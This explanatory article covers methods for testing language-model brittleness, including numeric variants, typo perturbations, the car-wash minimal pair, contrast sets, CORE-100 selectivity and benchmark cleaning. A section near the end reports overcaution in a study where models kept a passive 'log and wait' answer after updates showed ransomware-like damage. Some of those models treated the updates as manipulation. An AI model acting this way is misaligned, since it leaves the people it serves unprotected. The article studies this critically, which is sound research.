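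Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the variants, though the drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing only the names had a smaller effect than changing the numbers.

They also made some questions longer. For example, a question about the cost of a phone call gained a second price change and then a discount. Accuracy fell, but the longer questions are harder, so the drop is not evidence of brittleness.

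Irrelevant remarks, like the one about five smaller kiwis, caused the largest drops in accuracy. Accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and significantly even for o1-preview. Models often turned the remark into a calculation. Many subtracted the small kiwis, and some multiplied whenever a question mentioned a discount, whether or not it applied.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried to make the irrelevant remark easier to ignore. They showed models eight solved variants of the same question without the remark, so only the numbers and the remark were new. Most of the models they highlight barely improved, though a few weaker ones did much better. Examples of other questions with irrelevant remarks did not help Llama3-8B or Phi-3.

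The researchers hypothesised from these results that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. This hypothesis goes well beyond the evidence. A model could reason correctly about most problems and still tend to assume that every number in a question matters, which is usually true of school exercises.

Nezhurina and colleagues also note that changing the numbers did not reveal a clear breakdown in strong models such as GPT-4o. They consider their own puzzle the more revealing test, though it covers far fewer kinds of problems.

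### What survived the re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked whether the drop in accuracy from original questions to variants was larger than chance would explain. They reran 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight models that anyone can download, on the same 100 originals and 5,000 variants.

The 5,000 variants are not independent evidence. A model that can't handle percentages may fail all 50 variants of a question about percentages, but those failures show only one weakness on one template. An analysis that treats them as unrelated will understate the uncertainty in its results.

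A mixed-effects model avoids this mistake by estimating a separate difficulty for each template:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + shift for being a variant

Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The baseline allows some templates to be harder than others, and the shift measures whether variants are harder than originals from the same template. To measure the shift's uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and estimated the shift again. They did this 2,000 times for each model and counted the shift as statistically significant if nearly all the estimates fell on one side of zero.

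When the researchers tested each model separately, eight of the 20 showed a significant shift. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real shift, so 20 tests would produce about one by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for significance when there are many tests.

Only one model, Microsoft's phi-2, showed a statistically significant drop after the correction. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini had the next strongest result, falling from 87.0% to 79.4%. Its p-value, the probability of a shift at least this large arising by chance, was 0.013 before the correction and 0.25 after it.

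The other 19 models may also have been affected. With only 100 originals, the margin of error on a score of 80% is about 8 points either way, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 5 points. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average change was a drop of about 5 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, but all the models answered the same questions, so any difference between the originals and the variants could have affected them all.

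Długosz and colleagues found one such difference, which is that numbers in the variants tend to be larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range did not increase significantly. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants.

Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for people too, so a drop they cause is not evidence of brittleness. To allow for this, the researchers scored each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so a question containing 10 and 100 scores 1 + 2 = 3. When they added this score to the statistical model, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight AI models.

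They also rewrote the worked examples in four ways, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a written solution. With the programs, phi-2's drop disappeared. In the simpler of the two program formats, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. This suggests that phi-2 could usually work out which calculations to do but made mistakes doing them.

For five of the eight models, the difference was not significant with any of the new formats. Długosz and colleagues suggest several causes, including arithmetic, trouble tracking which number belongs to which object, and reliance on patterns from training. They acknowledge that these are hypotheses, because they did not look inside the models.

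Their reproduction also has weaknesses. Some of its scores differ from the published ones by more than 20 points, perhaps because developers had updated the models. The largest model the researchers tested had 27 billion parameters, and they left out newer models as well as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview.

The re-analysis undermines the claim that new numbers alone cause a general collapse, but it did not cover the irrelevant remarks, which produced the largest drops in the original study. Those drops should get the same statistical analysis and a comparison with people, because a schoolchild might also subtract the small kiwis if every number in the previous exercises had been needed.

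### Typos, spaces and paraphrases

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta first posted in March 2026, tests changes to how a question looks instead of to its names and numbers. The researchers applied these changes to eight existing benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. They used four kinds of change:

- changes to words, such as typos, extra spaces, or splitting and merging words
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question
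- added context, such as a persona for the model or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

A typo can make a question impossible to answer, for example by changing a crucial word. To check for this, the researchers had a language model judge a sample of every kind of change, and three experts reviewed the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the question still contained everything needed to answer it.

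The table gives the fall in accuracy from the unchanged questions to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

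The largest drop in accuracy, about 21%, came from padding Llama 3.1 8B's questions. This is good evidence of brittleness, because a blank line or a pair of quotation marks would hardly affect a person. The two commercial models lost little accuracy from padding and more when the words changed. Typos and missing spaces can also slow people down, so these drops are harder to interpret without a human comparison.

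All the figures are for the worst change of each kind. If an evaluator tries several harmless changes and reports only the lowest score, random variation alone will usually produce a small drop. This might explain some of the 1% or 2% drops, but it could not plausibly explain a 21% drop.

The changes could also add up. Applying two at once to Qwen3-8B on MMLU reduced accuracy by up to about 45%. Among six open-weight models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, so a small lead on a benchmark may depend on how the questions happen to look.

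The settings probably made the commercial models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing made it more accurate overall, but its average loss from three harmful word changes fell only slightly, from 2.79% to 2.38%.

### How much of the variation comes from wording?

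The *Brittlebench* researchers also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. They marked each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then split the variance:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in many wordings. It always solves six of them and solves each of the other four in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance across wordings is zero for the first six questions and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each of the other four, which averages to 0.10 over all ten. Wording therefore accounts for 0.10 / 0.16, or about 63%, of the total variance.

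In *Brittlebench*, this share was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. As in Potash's study, the researchers ran each wording only once, so these figures include some random variation between attempts and are upper limits.

A high share also doesn't mean that a model makes many errors, because the share is a ratio, like error-incoherence, and the commercial models had less variance in total. Not all the errors it measures are systematic, since a model that is guessing may change its answer after any edit. To show a systematic error, an evaluator must find that the same change repeatedly lowers accuracy, as padding did for Llama 3.1 8B.

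### When a drop is evidence of brittle competence

A drop in performance on the variants is evidence of brittle competence only if the model does well on the usual form of the task. A model that fails both the original and the variants may lack the skill. When no version is clearly the usual one, as with the Alice puzzle, evaluators can use control questions to check whether the model has the skill.

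The variants also have to be no harder than the original question for people with the same skill. The best check is to give both versions to people. Where that isn't practical, evaluators can match the size of the numbers, the length of the text and the number of steps, and can let the model use a calculator if they aren't testing arithmetic.

A gap in accuracy between versions of a question is evidence of brittleness only if it is larger than random variation would explain. To show this for a single puzzle, evaluators need many attempts at each version. To show it for a whole type of problem, they also need many templates and a statistical test that doesn't treat variants of one template as independent. GPT-4's differences in accuracy across versions of the Alice puzzle are far too large to be chance, but they come from a few closely related puzzles and can't show how often it would fail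 on others. Evaluators who test many models or many changes also need to correct for the number of comparisons.

An evaluator who chose a template because a model failed on it should check whether the score also drops on new templates. Unpublished templates are best because the model may have seen published questions in training. This can hide brittleness if it raises scores on the variants, or exaggerate brittleness if it raises scores on the originals.

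Finally, the drop should persist when the model has a clear prompt and room to reason. If the drop disappears with a different answer format, the model is sensitive to format, but the evaluator can't conclude that it lacks the skill being tested.

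## How do evaluators check that a correct answer rests on the right fact?

Evaluators can also do the reverse of a variation test, changing the one fact that decides the right answer and checking whether the model's answer changes with it. This catches correct answers reached for the wrong reason, which an ordinary test counts as successes.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) identifies the chatbots as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four said to walk, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

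A few days later Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the question for the company Opper. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. Eleven models chose correctly on a single attempt. When Wunderlich asked every model ten more times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right on some attempts, and 33 were never right. Ten successes out of ten show only that a model's success rate is above about 74%, so even the five might sometimes fail.

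The wrong answers gave much the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel. Some came close to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, when the car would still be at home.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". More than a quarter made the same mistake as the models, and only seven of the 53 models did better than the average person. The people had two buttons to choose from and little reason to think hard, so careful readers would probably do better. Even so, people make this error more often than the jokes about it suggest.

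### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro were two of the 11 models that were right on the first attempt. Their stated reasoning was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. The same argument would favour driving 50 metres to buy a newspaper. Sonar gave this argument again in all ten later attempts but concluded that the user should walk.

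Sonar's mistake was visible because it wrote out its argument. A model may give no explanation, though, or one that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A more reliable check is to ask a second question in which the car doesn't need to be at the car wash, such as whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card. The two answers together distinguish four kinds of model:

| Washing the car | Buying a gift card | Likely explanation |
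|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The errand affects the answer |
| Drive | Drive | The model favours driving whatever the errand |
| Walk | Walk | The short distance decides the answer |
| Walk | Drive | The model has the effect of the errand backwards |

A model that always answers "drive" gets full marks on a test that includes only questions about washing the car. Two questions form a minimal pair if they differ in one fact and have different right answers.

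### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They were worried about test sets on which models could score well by using shortcuts, like the word-overlap rule that BERT followed. In their method, experts take questions from an existing test and edit each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. A question and its edited versions make up a contrast set.

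In one example, a model gets two photographs and has to classify a sentence about them as true or false. The original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose as face to face in one photograph. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false.

The edits have to be small so that they leave any misleading cue in place. If a model answers "true" because of a phrase in both versions, it will answer "true" to both and get one of them wrong. Gardner and colleagues also proposed a score called contrast consistency, which gives a model credit only if it answers every question in the set correctly. They wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%.

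Gardner and colleagues built on older examples of the same kind, including ones that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. They also point out that a contrast set can show that a model relies on the wrong thing but can't confirm that it relies on the right one. A model that passes the car-wash pair might have learned only to associate gift cards with walking.

### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used paired questions to study the car-wash failure in detail. They began with seven open-weight models, whose internal probabilities they could read directly. After each question, they compared how probable the model considered "walk" and "drive" as the answer:

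s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to "walk" than to "drive". At a score of 2.3, "walk" is about ten times as probable as "drive". The score doesn't vary between attempts because the model doesn't generate any text.

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings that the researchers tried. They did little better when the errand was filling the tank or replacing a flat tyre, and favoured driving in only 9 of 108 cases across the three errands. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in 16 of 18 cases.

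The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but washing a car requires driving at any distance. If the need to bring the car determined the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and would hardly change.

In fact, the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores, only from a lower starting point. Four of the seven models illustrate this:

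| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance tested at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

The errand affects these models, because the score for the car wash is lower than the score for coffee. But in most of them the effect is too small to outweigh the short distance, and Qwen3-32B, for example, favours walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

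Li and colleagues argue that GPT-OSS-120B answers correctly for much the same reason that the others answer wrongly. It has only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away, so a modest effect from the errand is enough to change its answer. The curves fit that description, but GPT-OSS-120B does favour walking for coffee and driving for the car wash at that distance, which is the pattern a minimal pair is meant to reward. But its margin is thin. For a tyre shop ten metres away, the errand lowered its score by only about half a point, and it slightly favoured walking.

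The study reports correlations of at least 0.80 between each errand's curve and the coffee-shop curve, but any two curves that fall with distance tend to correlate. The stronger evidence is that distance affects the car-wash answer at all.

The same models usually did better with other kinds of hidden requirement. When a cheaper business could not provide the service needed, five of six models favoured the right option at every price tested. When someone had to get a heavy purchase home, four of six favoured the right option at every distance. The car-wash failure is therefore not a general inability to account for unstated requirements.

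### Five hundred everyday questions

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to find out how widespread such failures are. Each of its main questions contains a tempting detail, such as a short distance or a low price, and an unstated requirement that overrides it. They gave each of 14 models ten attempts at every prompt.

On the 142 main questions, the models averaged 84.2% accuracy. They did worst when an object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. On those questions they averaged 61.5%, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%. They averaged above 80% on every other kind of requirement.

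The models' average accuracy also rose from 70.0% with the strongest version of the tempting detail to 84.3% with the weakest. This fits the distance experiment, but some of the questions are faulty. In the only family of questions that the study prints in full, the strong version places the car wash 50 metres from the front door and asks whether to walk or drive. The question doesn't include the goal of getting a car washed, so "walk" is a sensible answer.

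HOB also has 141 rewritten questions in which the requirement no longer applies. Average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%, which suggests that some models had been choosing the more cautious option by default. But the rewrites changed too much to prove this. For example, one replaced a car wash before a road trip with a gift card for a friend's birthday. When the researchers checked 100 pairs, only four qualified as minimal pairs.

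*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on a benchmark of 1,145 questions about plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each question includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to calculate in 54.8% of cases. However, Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed during development, so the figure is a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Since every plan is impossible, a model that is too quick to object would also do well on the benchmark. Testing for this would require matched questions about plans that do work.

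### How CORE-100 pairs its questions

Li and colleagues' second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios in which changing one fact removes the hidden requirement. In one scenario, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry. The two versions of each scenario differ in length by at most two words.

The researchers drafted the scenarios with Claude, but people decided which to keep. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five raters for each version preferred the same action, with reasonable confidence, and the preferred action differed between the two versions. Two other people compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized each batch before showing it to any model they were testing.

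This process removed many questions whose intended answer was doubtful. One candidate question relied on the false premise that household bleach can't be used to chlorinate a pool. Another relied on the premise that a jewellery shop won't replace a watch battery, although many do. A model whose answer reflected these facts would have appeared to miss the requirement.

Using language models as raters would have been cheaper, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a risk. It concerns grammar tests made of sentence pairs, one acceptable and one not. If the models that check the pairs share the preferences of the models that are later tested, the check will tend to keep the pairs that models get right.

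The questions in CORE-100 can sound artificial. The researchers had planned to require an average naturalness rating of at least 4 out of 5, but no scenario that met the other conditions would have passed, so they lowered the requirement to 3. They based this change only on the ratings, before they had any results from models.

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

Each scenario has one action that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving. Let pA be the share of attempts in which a model picks that action when the requirement applies, and pR the share in which it picks the same action when the requirement is gone. Selectivity is the difference between them:

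S = pA − pR

An ordinary test measures only pA. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (pA + (1 − pR)) = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always says "drive" has a pA of 1 and a pR of 1. It scores 100% on the usual test, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A model that always says "walk" gets the same selectivity and balanced accuracy, as does one that picks between the two answers at random.

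Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91. The usual test overstates its performance by 9 percentage points.

In general, the overstatement is half the difference between two error rates:

pA − balanced accuracy = ½ × (pR − (1 − pA))

Here pR is how often the model acts on a requirement that isn't there, and 1 − pA is how often it misses one that is. The usual test gives a model too high a score whenever pR is greater than 1 − pA.

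### How the ranking changed

In July 2026, the researchers gave ten models seven attempts at each question. The models chose between two labelled options, so a simple program could read their answers.

| Model | pA | pR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 90.8% |
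| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 93.3% |

All ten models scored lower on balanced accuracy than on the usual measure, and all ten gaps remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. The order at the top is uncertain because the margins of error for the first five models overlap. The evidence that the usual measure overstates every model's performance is much stronger.

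The errors were mostly systematic. In nearly every scenario, one answer clearly predominated across a model's seven attempts at each version. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose correctly in both versions of 81 scenarios. In the other 19, it usually chose the action that the requirement called for even when the requirement was gone. GPT-OSS-120B also had 19 scenarios of that kind, plus 14 in which it answered both versions as if the requirement were absent.

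Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the human raters, but the human score is inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and dropped those on which people disagreed. A fair comparison would have new people answer the final questions. Even the original raters acted on an absent requirement about 10% of the time, so people make this mistake too.

Balanced accuracy also treats the two mistakes as equally serious, which they often aren't. Someone wrongly told to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card can still buy it, but someone wrongly told to walk to the car wash can't wash the car. The two error rates are therefore more informative than their average for judging whether advice is useful, though both kinds of mistake matter for judging whether a model's answer depends on the requirement.

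### Objects that have to be present

The two benchmarks agree on which requirements models miss most often:

| Requirement | Example | HOB accuracy | CORE-100 pA | CORE-100 pR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be there | The car at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| The method must be able to do the job | A sofa is too heavy to carry | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
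| The business must offer the service | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| A step or time limit must be met | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

In CORE-100, the models acted on nonexistent requirements about equally often in every category, but they missed real requirements mainly when an object had to be present. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they chose driving in only 46% of attempts on average.

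Li and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. On the questions about objects, GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of attempts, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 in 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all of them. There were only 16 such scenarios, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The car-wash question may also have been in some models' training data, since it had been famous for five months.

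The researchers also stated the requirement in some prompts, for example by adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. So these models can often use the fact when it is in the prompt but fail to supply it themselves. Models that seldom missed the requirement gained little.

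### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Some early results suggested that better instructions would be enough. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Attempts that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the parked car | 30% |
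| Adviser, with a four-step framework | 85% |
| Adviser, with the framework and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, with further background | 100% |

The framework required the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before giving advice. Writing down the task seems to have mattered most. In all 17 successful attempts with the framework and no added facts, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person.

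The improvement disappeared in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the framework on its own scored 100%, first in 20 attempts and then in 100. Inside the more than 60 lines of instructions for an interview-coaching product, it scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before its reasoning. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash.

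This explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many other ways. All three conditions also included the framework, so we can't tell how much of the 100% was due to the framework and how much to the newer model. And both of Jo's studies used a single question whose answer is always "drive", so a prompt that made the model favour driving would have done just as well.

Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to check whether correct answers rest on the right fact. They tested three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. They registered these 12 comparisons before running them. Only one improvement survived correction for multiple comparisons, a 0.041 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal. Half of the 12 estimates were negative.

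Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. Its pA rose by 0.004, but its pR rose by 0.049, so it acted on absent requirements more often. A test with only the usual questions would have missed the harm. A fourth instruction, which the researchers kept out of the 12, was to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's pR by 0.31 and left its pA almost unchanged.

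Listing conditions had looked more helpful on HOB, where it raised the share of all 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. The model improved both on questions with a hidden requirement and on questions without one, so a general shift towards caution can't explain the gain. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer formats and grading, and Li and colleagues could not determine which of these explained the different results.

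Llama 4 Scout's overall score on HOB rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but this gain was misleading. Its score on questions with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was meant to raise, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

This doesn't refute Jo's finding that a framework can help a model that always fails a particular question. Most of the models in the CORE-100 experiment already identified nearly all the requirements, so a prompt had little room to improve pA. But the experiment shows that an instruction that works on one famous question may not improve selectivity in general.

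### When the grader knows the hidden requirement

Evaluators who use a model as a grader often tell it what a question is testing. This can cause serious grading errors with paired questions, because the hidden requirement applies to only one version in each pair.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers to CORE-100 questions, already knowing which answers were correct. GPT-5.4 graded all 480 correctly when its instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the response being graded. A second set of instructions also described the scenario's hidden requirement, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle, and named the tempting wrong answer. The researchers used the same description for every version of a scenario.

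With the extra information, GPT-5.4 still graded correctly wherever the requirement applied. But 120 of the answers were to questions with the requirement removed, and GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct ones wrong. It had been given the right answer each time, but it followed the description of the requirement instead.

Such grades would mislead evaluators about almost any model. A perfectly selective model would appear to choose the wrong action nearly every time the requirement was absent, so its measured selectivity would be close to 0 instead of 1. Evaluators can avoid this by having a program read the chosen option, as Li and colleagues did for their main results, or by writing separate grading instructions for each version.

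### Safety decisions when the facts change

A model can also stick to a cautious rule after new facts have made the rule harmful. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, a May 2026 study by Dasol Choi and Alex Kwon, tests for this with paired scenarios. In one example, a program is writing heavily to a company's file server. At first the activity matches a scheduled overnight job, so the sensible response is to log it and wait for a member of staff. Then an update shows that the program is scrambling files and has changed over 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. The right response is now to stop the program immediately.

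For their main experiment, Choi and Kwon added updates of this kind to 351 multiple-choice questions from a safety benchmark, and to 200 commonsense questions for comparison. The answer options stayed the same, but the update changed which one was best. They counted a model as brittle on a question if it chose the right answer before the update and kept it afterwards.

All 12 models were brittle more often on safety questions than on commonsense ones. The gap averaged 17.4 percentage points and ranged from 0.8 for Qwen3-32B to 55.8 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Because the two sets of questions came from different benchmarks, some of the gap may reflect differences in the questions or in how clearly the updates changed the answer.

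Failure to understand the update doesn't seem to be the main cause. Choi and Kwon examined 121 failures in which 11 models had explained their choices. For ten of the models, every explanation acknowledged the new information. Most of the explanations said the model would not take that kind of action in any situation.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different reason in two thirds of its 21 explanations, treating the update as invented or manipulative. Choi and Kwon consider this suspicion excessive, partly because the model showed none on commonsense questions. But attackers do send AI systems false reports to provoke drastic action, and a model that sees only a text prompt can't check whether a report is true. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may count reasonable distrust as brittleness.

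The test can also miss some brittle models, as the original car-wash question can. Every update in the test is a good reason to change the answer, so a model that accepted any update would never count as brittle. To catch such a model, evaluators would need to add false or irrelevant updates and check that its answer stayed the same.

In a smaller experiment, Choi and Kwon tested whether automatic safety filters would catch harmful inaction in 24 scenarios like the one about the file server. Three filters that received only the proposed action caught none of the 24, since "log and wait" looks harmless on its own. A model that also received the current state of the system caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct responses. Choi and Kwon treat its perfect score as an upper limit because it had the same information as the system it was checking.

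## How do evaluators find failure patterns they did not expect?

Variation tests and minimal pairs work only when an evaluator already suspects a weakness. For example, evaluators wrote paired questions about car washes only after chatbots had told someone to walk to one. To find weaknesses nobody suspects, evaluators look for what a model's mistakes have in common, either by reading them or by having a computer group them. With either method, some apparent mistakes will be faults in the test, and some apparent patterns will be due to chance.

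### Reading every mistake

Researchers tend to abandon a benchmark once models score 90% to 95% on it, because they assume that the remaining mistakes are label errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether this was true. They cleaned samples from fifteen such benchmarks until, as far as they could tell, a perfect model would score 100%. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks. Their procedure, including the search for patterns, has six steps:

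1. Run several models on every item.
2. Read every item that at least one model gets wrong.
3. Correct the answer key where it is wrong, and remove items whose wording is faulty.
4. Read the models' reasoning on the failures that remain, and guess at a pattern.
5. Write new items that fit the guess.
6. Measure how often models fail the new items.

One question in the SVAMP benchmark states that you have 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags you have. The answer key listed 2, so the researchers changed it to 14. They removed a GSM-8K question about a farm that has ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty by the end, because no answer to it could be right.

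| Kind of task | Benchmarks | Items checked | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SingleOp, SingleEq, MultiArith, SVAMP, GSM-8K, MMLU high-school mathematics | 1,312 | 83 (6.3%) |
| Logic | Three sets from BIG-bench | 600 | 9 (1.5%) |
| Reading tables | TabFact | 200 | 30 (15.0%) |
| Reading comprehension | HotpotQA, SQuAD2.0, DROP | 750 | 209 (27.9%) |
| Common sense | Winograd | 200 | 5 (2.5%) |
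| Images | VQA v2.0 | 600 | 352 (58.7%) |

Across the fourteen text benchmarks, 336 of 3,062 items (11%) were faulty. The figure for images is less meaningful, because the researchers removed both pictures in a pair if either was ambiguous. The logic items had few faults because computer programs generated them. Reading comprehension had many, partly because its questions often have good answers that the answer key omits. Some SQuAD2.0 questions make no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which someone wrote by changing "is" to "isn't" in a sensible question.

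In GSM-8K, 27 of 300 items (9%) were faulty, yet leading models had been scoring about 95%. The models must therefore have matched the answer key on some of the faulty items, perhaps by reading an ambiguous question the same way its author did.

Cleaning the benchmarks removed 77% of the models' apparent failures on SVAMP, 48% on GSM-8K and only 10% on Winograd. Label errors therefore explain most of the last few percent of failures on some benchmarks but not on others, and evaluators can tell which only by reading the items.

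The counts of faulty items are minimums, because nobody reads an item if every model agrees with its wrong answer key, as models that share errors may do. People also make mistakes when they correct a benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics items with another team's corrections and disagreed on one, where an expert on the other team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The hardest material Vendrow's team cleaned was high-school mathematics. Harder coding and mathematics benchmarks also contain faulty items, but checking those takes experts.

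### Two patterns in the mistakes that remained

The researchers ran 24 models and settings on the cleaned items, and every one made at least one mistake on GSM-8K. In one question, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She has invited 16 people and the bags cost $2 each, so the correct answer is $24. Ten models answered $18, the result of allowing for the absent guests twice.

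A mistake like this might be peculiar to one question, so Vendrow and colleagues looked for odd reasoning that might recur elsewhere. A history question in DROP asked which of two events happened second, the Russians blocking Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Nine models gave the wrong answer, though most of them had first worked out the right order. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reasoned that the blockade came first and the treaty later, then gave the blockade as its answer.

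The researchers guessed that models tend to name the first event when asked for the second. To test this, they had GPT-4o write 50 paragraphs about historical topics and choose two events with a clear order from each. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the events in the question, which made 100 new items.

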